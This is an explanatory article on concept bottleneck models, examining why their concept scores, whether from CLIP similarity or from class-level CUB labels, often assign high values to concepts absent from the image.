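# Overlap and ambiguity in the concept scores of concept bottleneck models

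## How a concept bottleneck model scores concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that predicts in two steps. For example, a CBM that identifies birds first scores a photograph on a list of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and then predicts the species from those scores alone. An ordinary neural network also computes intermediate values between the pixels and the species, but those values have no names. Researchers build CBMs because a person can read the concept scores.

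The concept scores often look odd. A CBM may identify a crow correctly and still give a sizeable score to "red wing", or to a leg colour when the legs are outside the frame. Only some of these scores are mistakes, and identifying them requires a fairly exact understanding of what the model computes.

### The two stages

Call the image x. A neural network h turns it into concept scores, c = h(x), with one number for each entry in the concept vocabulary (the list of concepts the model may use). A label head f then turns c into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The label head is usually linear:

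fₖ(c) = bₖ + wₖ₁c₁ + wₖ₂c₂ + …

Here wₖⱼ is the weight of concept j for class k, and bₖ is a constant. The product wₖⱼcⱼ is the contribution of concept j to class k, and explanations usually show the largest contributions. The "bottleneck" is the rule that f receives only c.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to 2009 systems for recognising faces and animals, which end-to-end neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. The paper revived the idea with a simple method that works on any network. The method resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty when a unit disagrees with the human label for its concept. On a test with 200 bird species, the paper's best concept bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the images, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026)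 surveys more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models and their variants.

Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways, and the choice affects what the scores mean. In independent training, the label head f learns from the human concept labels and receives the network's scores only at test time. In sequential training, h learns the concepts first, and f then learns from the scores h produces. Joint training fits both stages at once, on the sum of the class error and λ times the concept error, so a small λ lets the concept scores depart from the human labels when that reduces the class error. Joint training produced the 19.9% error rate; the other two methods had error rates of about 24%.

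### Inspection and intervention

Advocates of the design say it allows inspection, because a person can see which concepts led to a decision. They also say it allows intervention, in which a person overwrites a concept score and the label head recomputes the prediction without retraining. Knab and colleagues give the example of a model that mistakes a living room for a bedroom because it scores "bed" at 0.8. Setting that score to 0 changes the prediction to "living room".

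Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. Replacing two of the ten predicted values with the radiologists' values cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a very small λ, correcting the concept values made the grades slightly less accurate, because the scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

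In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether CBMs help people make decisions, using 705 participants across two studies. In one study, people sorted photographs of two sparrow species with or without help from a six-concept CBM. They got 73% right unaided, 79% when shown the predicted species, 82% when also shown the concepts, and 83% when they could also change the concepts. Only the two conditions with concepts were reliably better than no help, and neither was reliably better than the prediction alone. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. The rest got 86% right, which does beat the 79% for the prediction alone, but people who use a tool may also be people who try harder.

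In the other study, people tried to spot fraudulent emails using concepts that leave more to judgement, such as "time pressure". Changing the concepts brought no gain over seeing the prediction. Bogani and colleagues attribute part of the difference to fuzzy concepts. That is plausible, but the email task was also more familiar, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of vagueness. They also chose sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand, so their better result comes from a CBM with many of the usual problems already removed.

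According to *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), both promises hold only if the concepts correspond to the intended visual evidence, stay distinct from one another and carry no hidden extra information about the class. High accuracy does not guarantee any of these conditions.

### Scores from human labels

Concept scores originally came from a network trained on human labels. For each concept, the network computes a logit, which can be any real number, and a sigmoid function converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of −2 becomes about 0.12. No logit gives a probability of exactly 0, so even a concept with a very negative logit keeps a small score. Many label heads take the logits as input instead, so a strongly negative value can change the prediction as much as a positive one.

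Most experiments of this kind use CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered its 11,788 images of 200 species from the photo site Flickr and described them in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Crowdworkers marked 15 body parts in each image, noting whether each was visible, and answered 28 questions about colour, pattern and shape. The possible answers make up 312 yes-or-no attributes, including 15 for belly colour. The task is hard even for people, because some sparrow species look nearly identical to expert birdwatchers and branches hide parts of many perched birds. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of its images also occur in ImageNet, the collection on which many vision networks train first, so a network may have already seen some of the test images.

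CBM researchers rarely use all 312 CUB attributes. Koh and colleagues cut them to 112 and used majority vote to give every image of a species the same labels, called class-level labels. The knee x-rays have image-level labels, which radiologists recorded separately for each x-ray, so two knees with the same grade can differ in their concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes how the CUB version also splits each question into separate concepts, so "wing colour" becomes "has red wing colour", "has brown wing colour" and so on, each with its own score.

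### Scores from CLIP

Human labels are expensive, and most image collections have none for concepts. Since about 2022, many CBMs have instead taken their scores from a vision-language model, usually CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in space. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows, ignoring their lengths. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) have similarity 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows at right angles have similarity 0, and opposite arrows have −1. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, in batches of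 32,768 pairs. Training raised the similarity of the true pairs in each batch and lowered that of the mismatched ones.

CLIP can score a concept such as "red wing" without anyone having to label anything. It embeds the phrase and the photograph, and the similarity between the two embeddings is the CLIP score. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) feed these scores directly into a linear label head and force all its weights to be positive, so a concept can count against a class in their model only by adding more to another class's score.

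In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) train a new layer on top of an existing network so that each unit's activation roughly tracks the CLIP score for its concept across the training images. After filtering out unsuitable concepts, they standardise each unit to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An image that scores 0 on a concept is therefore about average for the dataset, and the concept may still be present.

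The two sources are not completely distinct. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) also describes a model that gets yes-or-no labels, with boxes around the evidence, from an automatic object detector and trains on them much as it would on labels from people.

### A small example

This example uses three bird classes and four concepts, with invented weights and constants of zero. The photograph shows a male northern cardinal, a red bird with a crest and a thick beak. It sits in deep shade with its crest flat, and a leaf covers part of the beak. Each table cell shows the concept score multiplied by that concept's weight for the class.

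| Concept | Score | Northern cardinal | Scarlet tanager | American crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red breast | 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −2 × 0.9 = −1.8 |
| black wing | 0.8 | −1.5 × 0.8 = −1.2 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 |
| crest | 0.1 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 | −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 |
| cone-shaped beak | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| **Class score** | | **1.9** | **2.8** | **−0.4** |

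The model predicts a scarlet tanager, which is red with black wings. An explanation would list "red breast" and "black wing" as the main reasons. A birdwatcher looking at the photograph would see that the wing is red but in shadow. Setting "black wing" to 0 gives scores of 3.1 for the cardinal, 1.2 for the tanager and −2.4 for the crow, so the model now correctly predicts a cardinal.

The scale of the scores also affects how much each concept contributes. Suppose crest scores average 0.4 over the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Standardised, the score of 0.1 becomes −1, and with the same weight of −1 it adds a full point to the tanager's score. The missing crest, which hardly counted before, is now a substantial reason to predict a tanager. Oikarinen and colleagues label such contributions "NOT". In their bird model, one contribution to the prediction of a red-headed woodpecker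 is, in effect, "NOT a rosy breast".

### Belonging to a class and being in the picture

Discussions of CBMs often fail to distinguish whether a concept belongs to the class from whether it is visible in the image. A crest belongs to the northern cardinal, but the photograph above does not show one, so "crest" is an absent concept there. "Black wing" is a non-matching concept because it does not belong to the cardinal. It would still be non-matching for the cardinal even if a crow with visible black wings were in the same photograph.

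CUB has many such cases. Bogani and colleagues point out that a bird photographed from behind may still be labelled "striped breast". Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, show a bird whose class-level labels include a leg colour that the annotator could not see. Koh and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated interventions on birds, so they used the species' value only for concepts visible in the photograph.

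Whether a concept score is good depends on whether the labels describe the class or the individual image. Training on class-level labels rewards a high "crest" score for the cardinal whose crest is flat, while training on image-level labels penalises it. CLIP's training used neither kind of label.

A sizeable score on a non-matching concept can therefore be correct, sometimes because the class description is incomplete. In the ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues, "citrus fruit" correctly has a large weight for both "orange" and "lemon". If the concept were listed only under "orange", a high score on a lemon would wrongly look like an error. Classes also share most of their features. Koh and colleagues, for example, kept only attributes that belong to at least 10 of the 200 species.

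Members of a class also vary. Female cardinals are mostly brown, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that sex and age create exceptions to their species-wide labels. Under a majority vote, a feature that appears in 40% of a species' photographs is labeled absent for the whole species, so a network that correctly detects it in one of those photographs contradicts the label.

A photograph of a cardinal may also contain snow, a feeder or another bird. Some vocabularies include such things on purpose. In one prompt, for example, Oikarinen and colleagues asked a language model for the things "most commonly seen around" a class. A middling probability can also be a fair estimate when the evidence is poor, like the 0.5 for the beak behind the leaf.

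None of this excuses the 0.8 for "black wing". The wing was red, nothing black was nearby, and the score changed the answer.

### Three meanings of "overlap"

Researchers use the word "overlap" in three senses. The simplest is that classes share concepts, as the cardinal and the tanager share a red breast. This overlap comes from the birds themselves and the choice of concepts, so it would remain even if every score were perfect. If two species have identical concept lists, separating them requires adding a concept on which they differ.

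Score overlap is the extent to which a concept's scores on images that show it cover the same range as its scores on images that do not. Suppose two birds with visible crests score 0.9 and 0.6 on "crest", and two without score 0.7 and 0.2. The crested bird scores higher in three of the four possible pairings. This fraction, 0.75, is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Debole and colleagues use to judge concept scores. An AUC of 1 means the two ranges do not overlap, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance. The scores don't need a meaningful zero, so the AUC works for both probabilities and CLIP scores. However, it depends on who labeled the birds as crested or not, and whether they judged by the species or the photograph.

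The scores of two different concepts can rise and fall together. Often they should, because some concepts occur together, as red breasts and cone-shaped beaks do on cardinals. This is a problem when one score carries information about the other concept, which is called entanglement. Debole and colleagues give the example of celebrity portraits where the score for "bangs" also depends on hair colour. Saralajew and colleagues point to one cause in the usual architecture, where all concept scores are computed from the same shared features and several can be high at once. Correlation alone cannot distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one. To tell them apart, one has to change a single thing in the image, such as the hair colour, and see which scores change.

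## Why image-text similarity gives absent concepts a score

OpenAI trained CLIP to match photographs with captions. The right caption has to score higher than the wrong ones, but the wrong ones can have any score below it. A CBM uses the same scores to indicate whether a concept is in the picture. The score of an absent concept therefore matters, but CLIP's training doesn't specify what it should be.

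### What the training leaves open

CLIP learns by reducing a contrastive loss, which Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, set out in full. Take a batch of N images with their N captions, and let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity of image i and caption j. The loss turns each image's similarities into probabilities:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / [exp(sᵢ₁/τ) + exp(sᵢ₂/τ) + … + exp(sᵢN/τ)]

The penalty for image i is −log pᵢᵢ, which is small when the image's own caption gets nearly all the probability. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. It is a learned parameter, and its value was 0.01 at the end of CLIP's training. The other half of the loss applies the same kind of penalty to each caption across the N images.

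Adding a constant a to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(a/τ), and this factor cancels. For example, if an image has similarities of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.20 with three captions, the probabilities at τ = 0.01 are 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. Subtracting 0.25 from each similarity gives 0, −0.02 and −0.05, and the probabilities stay the same. Training therefore does not favor a CLIP in which false captions score below zero over one in which they score 0.2.

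Networks can produce such a shift in practice. Suppose every image and text embedding gains one extra coordinate with the same value a, and its other coordinates are scaled down to keep its length at 1. Each similarity s then becomes (1 − a²)s + a², and a slightly lower temperature compensates for the factor 1 − a². If the extra coordinate is a for images and −a for texts, all similarities move down instead.

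If a network is trained on yes-or-no concept labels, adding a constant to all its logits changes its probabilities and usually makes its loss worse, so a logit of 0 still means even odds. CLIP's training lowers the similarity between a crow photograph and a caption about red wings only relative to the photograph's own caption, and its loss never measures whether a single phrase is true of a single image.

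The loss does restrict shifts that affect only some phrases. Raising one caption's similarity with every image doesn't change the half of the loss that matches that caption to its image, but in the half that matches images to captions, it makes the caption compete more strongly with the correct captions of other images. However, this restriction applies to the captions in the training data, and a phrase like "red wing" is rarely a whole caption.

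### The cone effect and the modality gap

Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, with a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. CLIP's embeddings are much closer together. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 images and their captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The average cosine was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions, and no pair of either kind fell below 0.01. The embeddings of each kind therefore lie within a narrow cone, a pattern the paper calls the cone effect.

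The cone effect does not depend on training. In a ResNet (a common type of image network) with random weights, pairs of embeddings had an average similarity of 0.99, and cones appeared even when the inputs were pure noise. Liang and colleagues attribute the effect to the nonlinear steps between a network's layers, which tend to make embeddings point in more similar directions.

Networks with different random weights put their embeddings in different cones. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, so the two sets of embeddings start out apart, and they stay apart after training. This separation is called the modality gap. In the trained model, the average image embedding and the average caption embedding were 0.82 apart, where each individual embedding has length 1.

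If these numbers all describe the same embeddings, we can use them to estimate the average similarity over all combinations of image and caption. This similarity is the dot product of the two averages. The squared distance between the averages equals the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. The squared lengths are the average similarities within each kind, about 0.47 and 0.51, so the dot product is (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2, or about 0.15.

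A concept score therefore has several parts. Write an image embedding as the average image m plus a deviation d, and a phrase embedding as the average phrase n plus a deviation e. Their similarity is

s = m·n + m·e + d·n + d·e

The first term is the same for every image and phrase. The second depends only on the phrase, and the third only on the image. Only d·e depends on how this phrase relates to this image, so an absent concept's score still includes the other three terms. In a collection of bird photographs, m represents the average bird photograph, so a phrase that suits birds in general has a high m·e, which raises its score on every image.

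Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. When Liang and colleagues moved the two sets of embeddings towards each other, the loss rose at CLIP's low temperature, so they concluded that training preserves a gap that random initial weights create. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, tested this by training two image encoders instead of one encoder for images and one for text. Each matching pair was the same photograph twice, and both sets of embeddings started in the same cone. After training, a linear classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder an embedding came from, so the loss itself had created a separation. But the two centres were only 0.06 apart, compared with 0.66 for a CLIP model that Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned on real captions with the standard loss. The experiment therefore explains the separation better than the size of the gap in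 CLIP.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, ran a similar experiment on handwritten digits, with two encoders that started from identical weights. A gap appeared at low temperatures. They attribute it to the loss contrasting images only with texts and never with other images, and they could shrink the gap by mixing both kinds of comparison.

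Theoretical work gives a different answer. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that the gap vanishes when the loss reaches its minimum, even if the embeddings lie in cones. In their analysis a gap remains when images and texts collapse into different lower-dimensional subspaces, and they observe such a collapse in CLIP. Another theory is that the gap arises because captions carry much less information than images. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* argues against it with a simplified case of two images that share a caption, in which training pulls all three points together. (*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) is a theoretical paper, and a case with three points is a long way from CLIP.)

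Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, suggest that the off-centre position is useful. Many captions in a batch also fit other images, and the offset lowers the penalty for these pairs, which training wrongly treats as mismatches. The dispute matters little for concept scores, because all of these papers accept that trained CLIP models have a gap.

### Checking the scales

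Published values for CLIP similarity seem to contradict each other. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to write an image as a sum of a few concepts. It reports an average similarity of about zero between MSCOCO images and captions, whereas CBM papers report clearly positive values, some far above 1.

Part of the difference is only notation. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores between about 12 and 20, which must be cosines multiplied by 100, since a cosine cannot exceed 1. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of about 0.3 for birds but only 0.012 or 0.013 for mammals. The mammal dataset has 85 concepts, and these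 scores are close to 1/85, or 0.0118. They have apparently gone through a softmax, the formula used in CLIP's loss, which makes all 85 scores add up to 1.

Two other papers provide more values within the range. *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026) compares concept words with images that suggest the concept without depicting it. *Modest-Align* (2025) compares photographs with their own captions. The values below are on the ordinary cosine scale.

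| Source | What it compares | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | MSCOCO images with captions in general | about 0 |
| Liang and colleagues (derived above) | MSCOCO images with captions in general | about 0.15 |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | birds, monuments and objects with the names of parts | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* | images with a concept they only suggest | mostly 0.20 to 0.25 |
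| Selvaraj and colleagues | birds with their eight highest-scoring concepts | about 0.25 to 0.31 |
| *Modest-Align* | MSCOCO images with their own captions | 0.30 on average |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of pairs. Bhalla and colleagues average over all combinations of photographs and captions, so nearly every caption is paired with a photograph it wasn't written for. A CBM for birds, however, compares bird photographs with phrases about birds, which are related to the image even when they are false.

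The first two rows compare the same kind of pair, so the choice of model probably explains much of that difference. Bhalla and colleagues use OpenCLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP in which two images or two captions have an average similarity of only about 0.3. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses one of OpenAI's models to grade captions, found no negative similarity between image and text in four collections, but warned that other CLIP models might behave differently. A threshold such as 0.2 therefore does not transfer from one model to another. In OpenCLIP, a score of zero means that the phrase fits the image about as well as a caption written for a different image does, so zero does not mean "absent" even when the average is zero.

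### Concept scores as a mixture of Gaussians

Even if the scores have no meaningful zero, we can still check whether images that contain a concept score higher than images that don't. In *CLIP-QDA*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023) plotted the scores of cat and car photographs for the concept "pointy-eared". The histogram had two peaks, with the cars at lower scores and the cats at higher ones.

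They model each class's scores as a Gaussian, the bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The distribution over all the images is then a weighted sum:

p(z) = P(cat) · N(z; μ_cat, σ_cat) + P(car) · N(z; μ_car, σ_car)

With many concepts, each class has a mean for each concept's score and a matrix that records how the scores vary together. The classifier, CLIP-QDA, uses Bayes' theorem to find the class under which an image's scores are most probable. It works without a zero point, because adding a constant to every score shifts the class means by the same amount.

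Kazmierczak and colleagues interpret the two humps as images without pointy ears and images with them. In this dataset, the same split separates cars from cats, so the plot cannot show whether the score responds to ears or to cats. The formula has one curve per class, so it gives a cat whose ears are outside the frame the same expected score as any other cat.

The Gaussian model makes score overlap easy to calculate. In an invented example, images that show a concept have a mean score of 0.24, images without it have a mean of 0.21, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.02. The means are therefore 1.5 standard deviations apart. The two curves share an area of 2Φ(−0.75), or 45%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is Φ(1.5/√2), or 0.86.

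This would be a fairly good detector, but single scores would still be misleading when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show the concept, and the threshold is halfway between the means, at 0.225. About 77 of those 100 images exceed the threshold, but so do about 204 of the other 900, so only 27% of the images above the threshold show the concept.

### The concept hallucination test

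Separating the concept from the class requires comparing images of the same class. Kazmierczak and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper, where they call a high score for an absent concept a "concept hallucination". They chose triplets of two classes and a concept that belongs only to the first, such as tiger cat, gondola and "tail", or Gothic architecture, Hispanic-Muslim architecture and "pointed arch".

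Each triplet gives three groups of images: the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it, and the second class. The researchers drew random samples of images ten times and averaged the concept's CLIP scores within each group. They used ten triplets from CUB, nine from MonumAI (a dataset of monuments in four architectural styles) and ten from ImageNet. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the group without the concept scored higher than the group with it.

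| Dataset | First class, concept present | First class, concept absent | Second class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The first two columns are nearly equal and the third is much lower, whereas a score that detected the concept would be high only in the first. On ImageNet, the average is 0.17 lower when the concept is out of view and a further 4.36 lower when the class changes. On CUB, the second column is slightly higher than the first. The scores mostly reflect whether the class usually has the concept, so a cat gets a high "tail" score even when its tail is not visible.

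The results for individual images agree. Within the first class, the raw CLIP score separates images with the concept from images without it at an AUC of 0.550 on MonumAI, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on CUB, all close to chance. The same paper's remedy, CHILI, tries to keep only the part of the score that comes from the right region of the image. It raises the AUC to between 0.53 and 0.60.

The paper gives ± values between 1.4 and 2.8 for the averages but does not define them. They could describe the spread across images, triplets or repetitions, so a reader cannot tell from them whether a difference as small as 0.17 is real. The evidence for a difference between classes is stronger, because that difference is large in all three datasets.

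The test may make CLIP look worse than it is. The images without the concept include more close-ups, which the researchers say raises their scores. CUB has no outlines of body parts, so the researchers used an automatic object detector to identify which images show each concept. One CUB triplet pairs the whip-poor-will with "brown or grayish body", which describes practically every photograph of a whip-poor-will. The images counted as lacking this concept are probably ones where the detector missed it, and such mistakes bring the scores in the first two columns closer together. This problem matters less for ImageNet and MonumAI, which have annotations for the parts themselves.

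The second class is also often very different from the first, such as a gondola compared with a cat. The test therefore shows that a cat without a visible tail scores higher on "tail" than a boat does, but it reveals little about how similar animals compare. Still, the result fits other evidence. In *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026), a cat's "tail" score is high even when the photograph shows only its face, and scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together. In *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy*, images paired with concepts they evoke but do not show also score well above unrelated pairs.

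### Concepts from experts

Many CLIP-based CBMs take their concepts from a language model, so a poor vocabulary could cause some of these scores. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore tested CLIP on expert-defined concepts, using datasets with known concept labels. A linear label head predicted the class from the CLIP scores.

| Dataset | Concepts | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
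| CUB | 312 | 75.84% | 24.43% |
| AwA2 (mammals) | 85 | 90.14% | 49.02% |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 18 | 95.63% | 58.85% |

Class accuracy was only about four percentage points below that of a classifier with no concepts, even though many of the concept scores were wrong. The exact concept accuracies need some caution because they depend on which similarities count as "yes", and nothing in CLIP's training fixes that cut-off. The rankings don't depend on a cut-off, and they also contain errors. For a chimpanzee, the eight highest-scoring concepts included "hooves", "tusks", "horns" and "tail", none of which chimpanzees have.

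Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts. One red bird scored 0.294 on "red breast", 0.290 on "red eye" and 0.283 on "red wing". CLIP's single image embedding evidently encodes that the picture contains a red bird, but its similarity to the concept text does not reliably show which part is red. A concept vocabulary that splits colour by body part, as CUB's does, depends on this distinction.

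CLIP's image encoder captures at least part of the information needed to tell which concepts are present. Selvaraj and colleagues added a small trainable layer that takes the encoder's features for patches of the image, and trained it with concept labels for nine images of each bird species. Concept accuracy on CUB rose from 24.43% to 63.53%, and class accuracy rose to 81.45%. For the red bird, "black eye" now had one of the highest scores. However, the training also rewarded similar concept scores for images of the same class, so part of the gain may come from learning what each species usually looks like.

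### What normalisation does to zero

Raw CLIP scores can make absent concepts look important in an explanation. If two concepts each have a weight of 10, an absent one that scores 0.21 contributes 2.1 to the class score, and a present one that scores 0.24 contributes 2.4. The label head can still classify well because its constant term cancels whatever the scores have in common, but this doesn't change the listed contributions. Most CBMs therefore rescale their scores before using them.

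Standardising subtracts each concept's average, which removes the terms m·n and m·e from the formula above because they are the same for every image. A score of zero then means "average for this dataset", so whether it suggests that the concept is present depends on how common the concept is. Min-max scaling, which Kazmierczak and colleagues use in CHOQOLATE, sets the lowest score in the training data to 0 and the highest to 1. The table applies both methods to the invented example with means of 0.21 and 0.24.

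| Scale | Typical image without the concept | Typical image with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Raw CLIP score | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Standardised, concept in 10% of images | −0.14 | 1.23 |
| Standardised, concept in 90% of images | −1.23 | 0.14 |
| Min-max, training scores from 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

A standardised score near zero usually means that the concept is absent if the concept is rare, and present if it is common. If a concept appears in no image, such as "steering wheel" in a collection of bird images, standardising gives the noise in its scores the same spread as any other concept's scores, and about half of the birds get a positive score.

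A min-max score depends on the two most extreme training images, so one unusual photograph can change the scores of the other images. These scores are easy to misread as probabilities, but the 0.44 in the table does not mean a 44% chance that the concept is present.

Neither method makes a score better at detecting its concept. Both keep the images in the same order for each concept, so the AUC does not change. If CLIP ranks cats with and without visible tails in random order, the standardised scores do too.

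The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues goes further, because it trains new units to imitate the CLIP scores. Let q be the list of one unit's activations over all the training images, and p the list of CLIP scores for its concept. The method standardises both lists, cubes every entry and takes the cosine similarity of the results:

similarity = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖)

The bars stand for standardising. Training adjusts the unit to make this "cos cubed" similarity as high as possible. Cubing gives extreme images much more influence. An image for which both lists have a value of 3 adds 27 × 27 = 729 to the numerator, while one for which both have a value of 1 adds only 1. The unit therefore learns mostly from the images with the highest and lowest CLIP scores, and the target provides little information about the middle of the range, where many doubtful cases lie.

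Standardising means that adding a constant to p or multiplying p by a positive number does not change the similarity, so the unit gets no information about which CLIP score corresponds to absence.

To keep the concepts truthful, Oikarinen and colleagues drop every unit whose similarity on validation images is below 0.45. This check compares the unit with CLIP, not with the contents of the photographs. A unit that copied CLIP perfectly, including its high "tail" scores for cats whose tails are out of frame, would get a similarity of 1.

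## How class information enters scores trained on human labels

CLIP's training doesn't specify what score an absent concept should get. Human labels do, but the usual CUB labels are the same for every image of a species. A network trained on them learns to give "crest" a high score even when a crested bird's crest is flat, and it can do this using anything in the image that identifies the species.

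### One list for each species

Each photograph in CUB has labels from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert, and many of the 312 attributes are hard to tell apart. Koh and colleagues mention that some workers call a species' belly red while others call it rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, the researchers replaced the individual answers with a majority vote for each species and kept the 112 attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote.

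The vote cancels many random errors, but it also makes the labels encode the species. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) fed the class-level labels directly into the linear label heads of their CBMs, and the heads predicted the correct species at least 98% of the time.

A network can also use the code in reverse, going from the species to its list of concepts. If it recognises a northern cardinal by any cue, it can output the cardinal's list and reach 100% concept accuracy without using the beak, legs or tail. Training does not discourage this, because the penalty depends only on the answers. Koh and colleagues report a concept error of about 3%, which is therefore weak evidence that the scores describe the photograph.

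In their audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the original image-level labels. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, so a typical photograph differs from its species' class-level labels on about 20 of the 112 concepts. Keeping only the answers the annotators were certain about raises the agreement to just 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator marked a concept that the class-level labels lack, often because birds of the same species vary. In the rest, the class-level labels include a concept that the annotator did not mark, for example because the part was hidden. Some disagreements are mistakes, such as tail concepts marked on a photograph that shows only a head.

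The audit concludes that a detector relying only on what is visible in the picture would agree with the class-level labels on only 82% of pairs, so common models must use species cues to reach 95%. This assumes that the annotators' answers are correct, but results in the audit's appendix suggest that they contain errors. CBMs trained on image-level labels matched the image-level labels of the test photographs on 80% of pairs, but matched the class-level labels, which were not used in training, on 84%. Training apparently averages out some of the annotators' errors, much as the vote does. A perfect detector could therefore score above 82%, by an unknown amount.

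Another, more direct result in the appendix concerns the concept embedding model (CEM), a CBM variant whose label head receives a vector for each concept instead of a single number. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded CEM's concept scores to yes or no, the rounded scores for a photograph differed from the nearest species' list on only about 4 of the 112 concepts. Choosing the species with the nearest list identified the correct species 70.5% of the time. CEM's scores thus look much more like a copied list than an annotator's answers do.

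### Detectors that agree with each other

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez reach a more favourable conclusion on CUB. They trained five CBMs separately and paired the concept detector of each with the label heads of the others. If a detector had encoded information in a way that only its own label head could decode, the swap would have ruined the predictions. Species accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 70.2%, and the detectors matched the class-level labels on 95.7% of concepts.

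The test can detect a private code. On synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, the researchers reduced λ, the weight of the concept labels in joint training, from 1 to 0.01. The models still classified almost perfectly with their own label heads, but accuracy after a swap fell from 100% to about 20%, and the concept scores matched the concept labels no better than chance.

But the test cannot detect species lookup, because the lists are public. Two detectors that recognise the species and output its list are perfectly interchangeable, even if they use different parts of the bird to recognise it.

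One of the paper's examples looks like lookup. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, an all-black bird, all five detectors identified the plumage as black. For "grey leg" they gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and for "all-purpose beak" 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93. Leg colour has little to do with beak shape, yet the two scores rise and fall together across detectors. This would happen if each detector were choosing between two species' lists of attributes, and the model did mistake the bird for a shiny cowbird. However, this is only one photograph, and the researchers picked it because the detectors disagreed.

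### Saliency maps and masks

Researchers had suspected for some years that concept scores depend on the wrong parts of the image. In 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* presented saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened under both joint and independent training, so the class error alone could not explain it. The paper also warned that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs.

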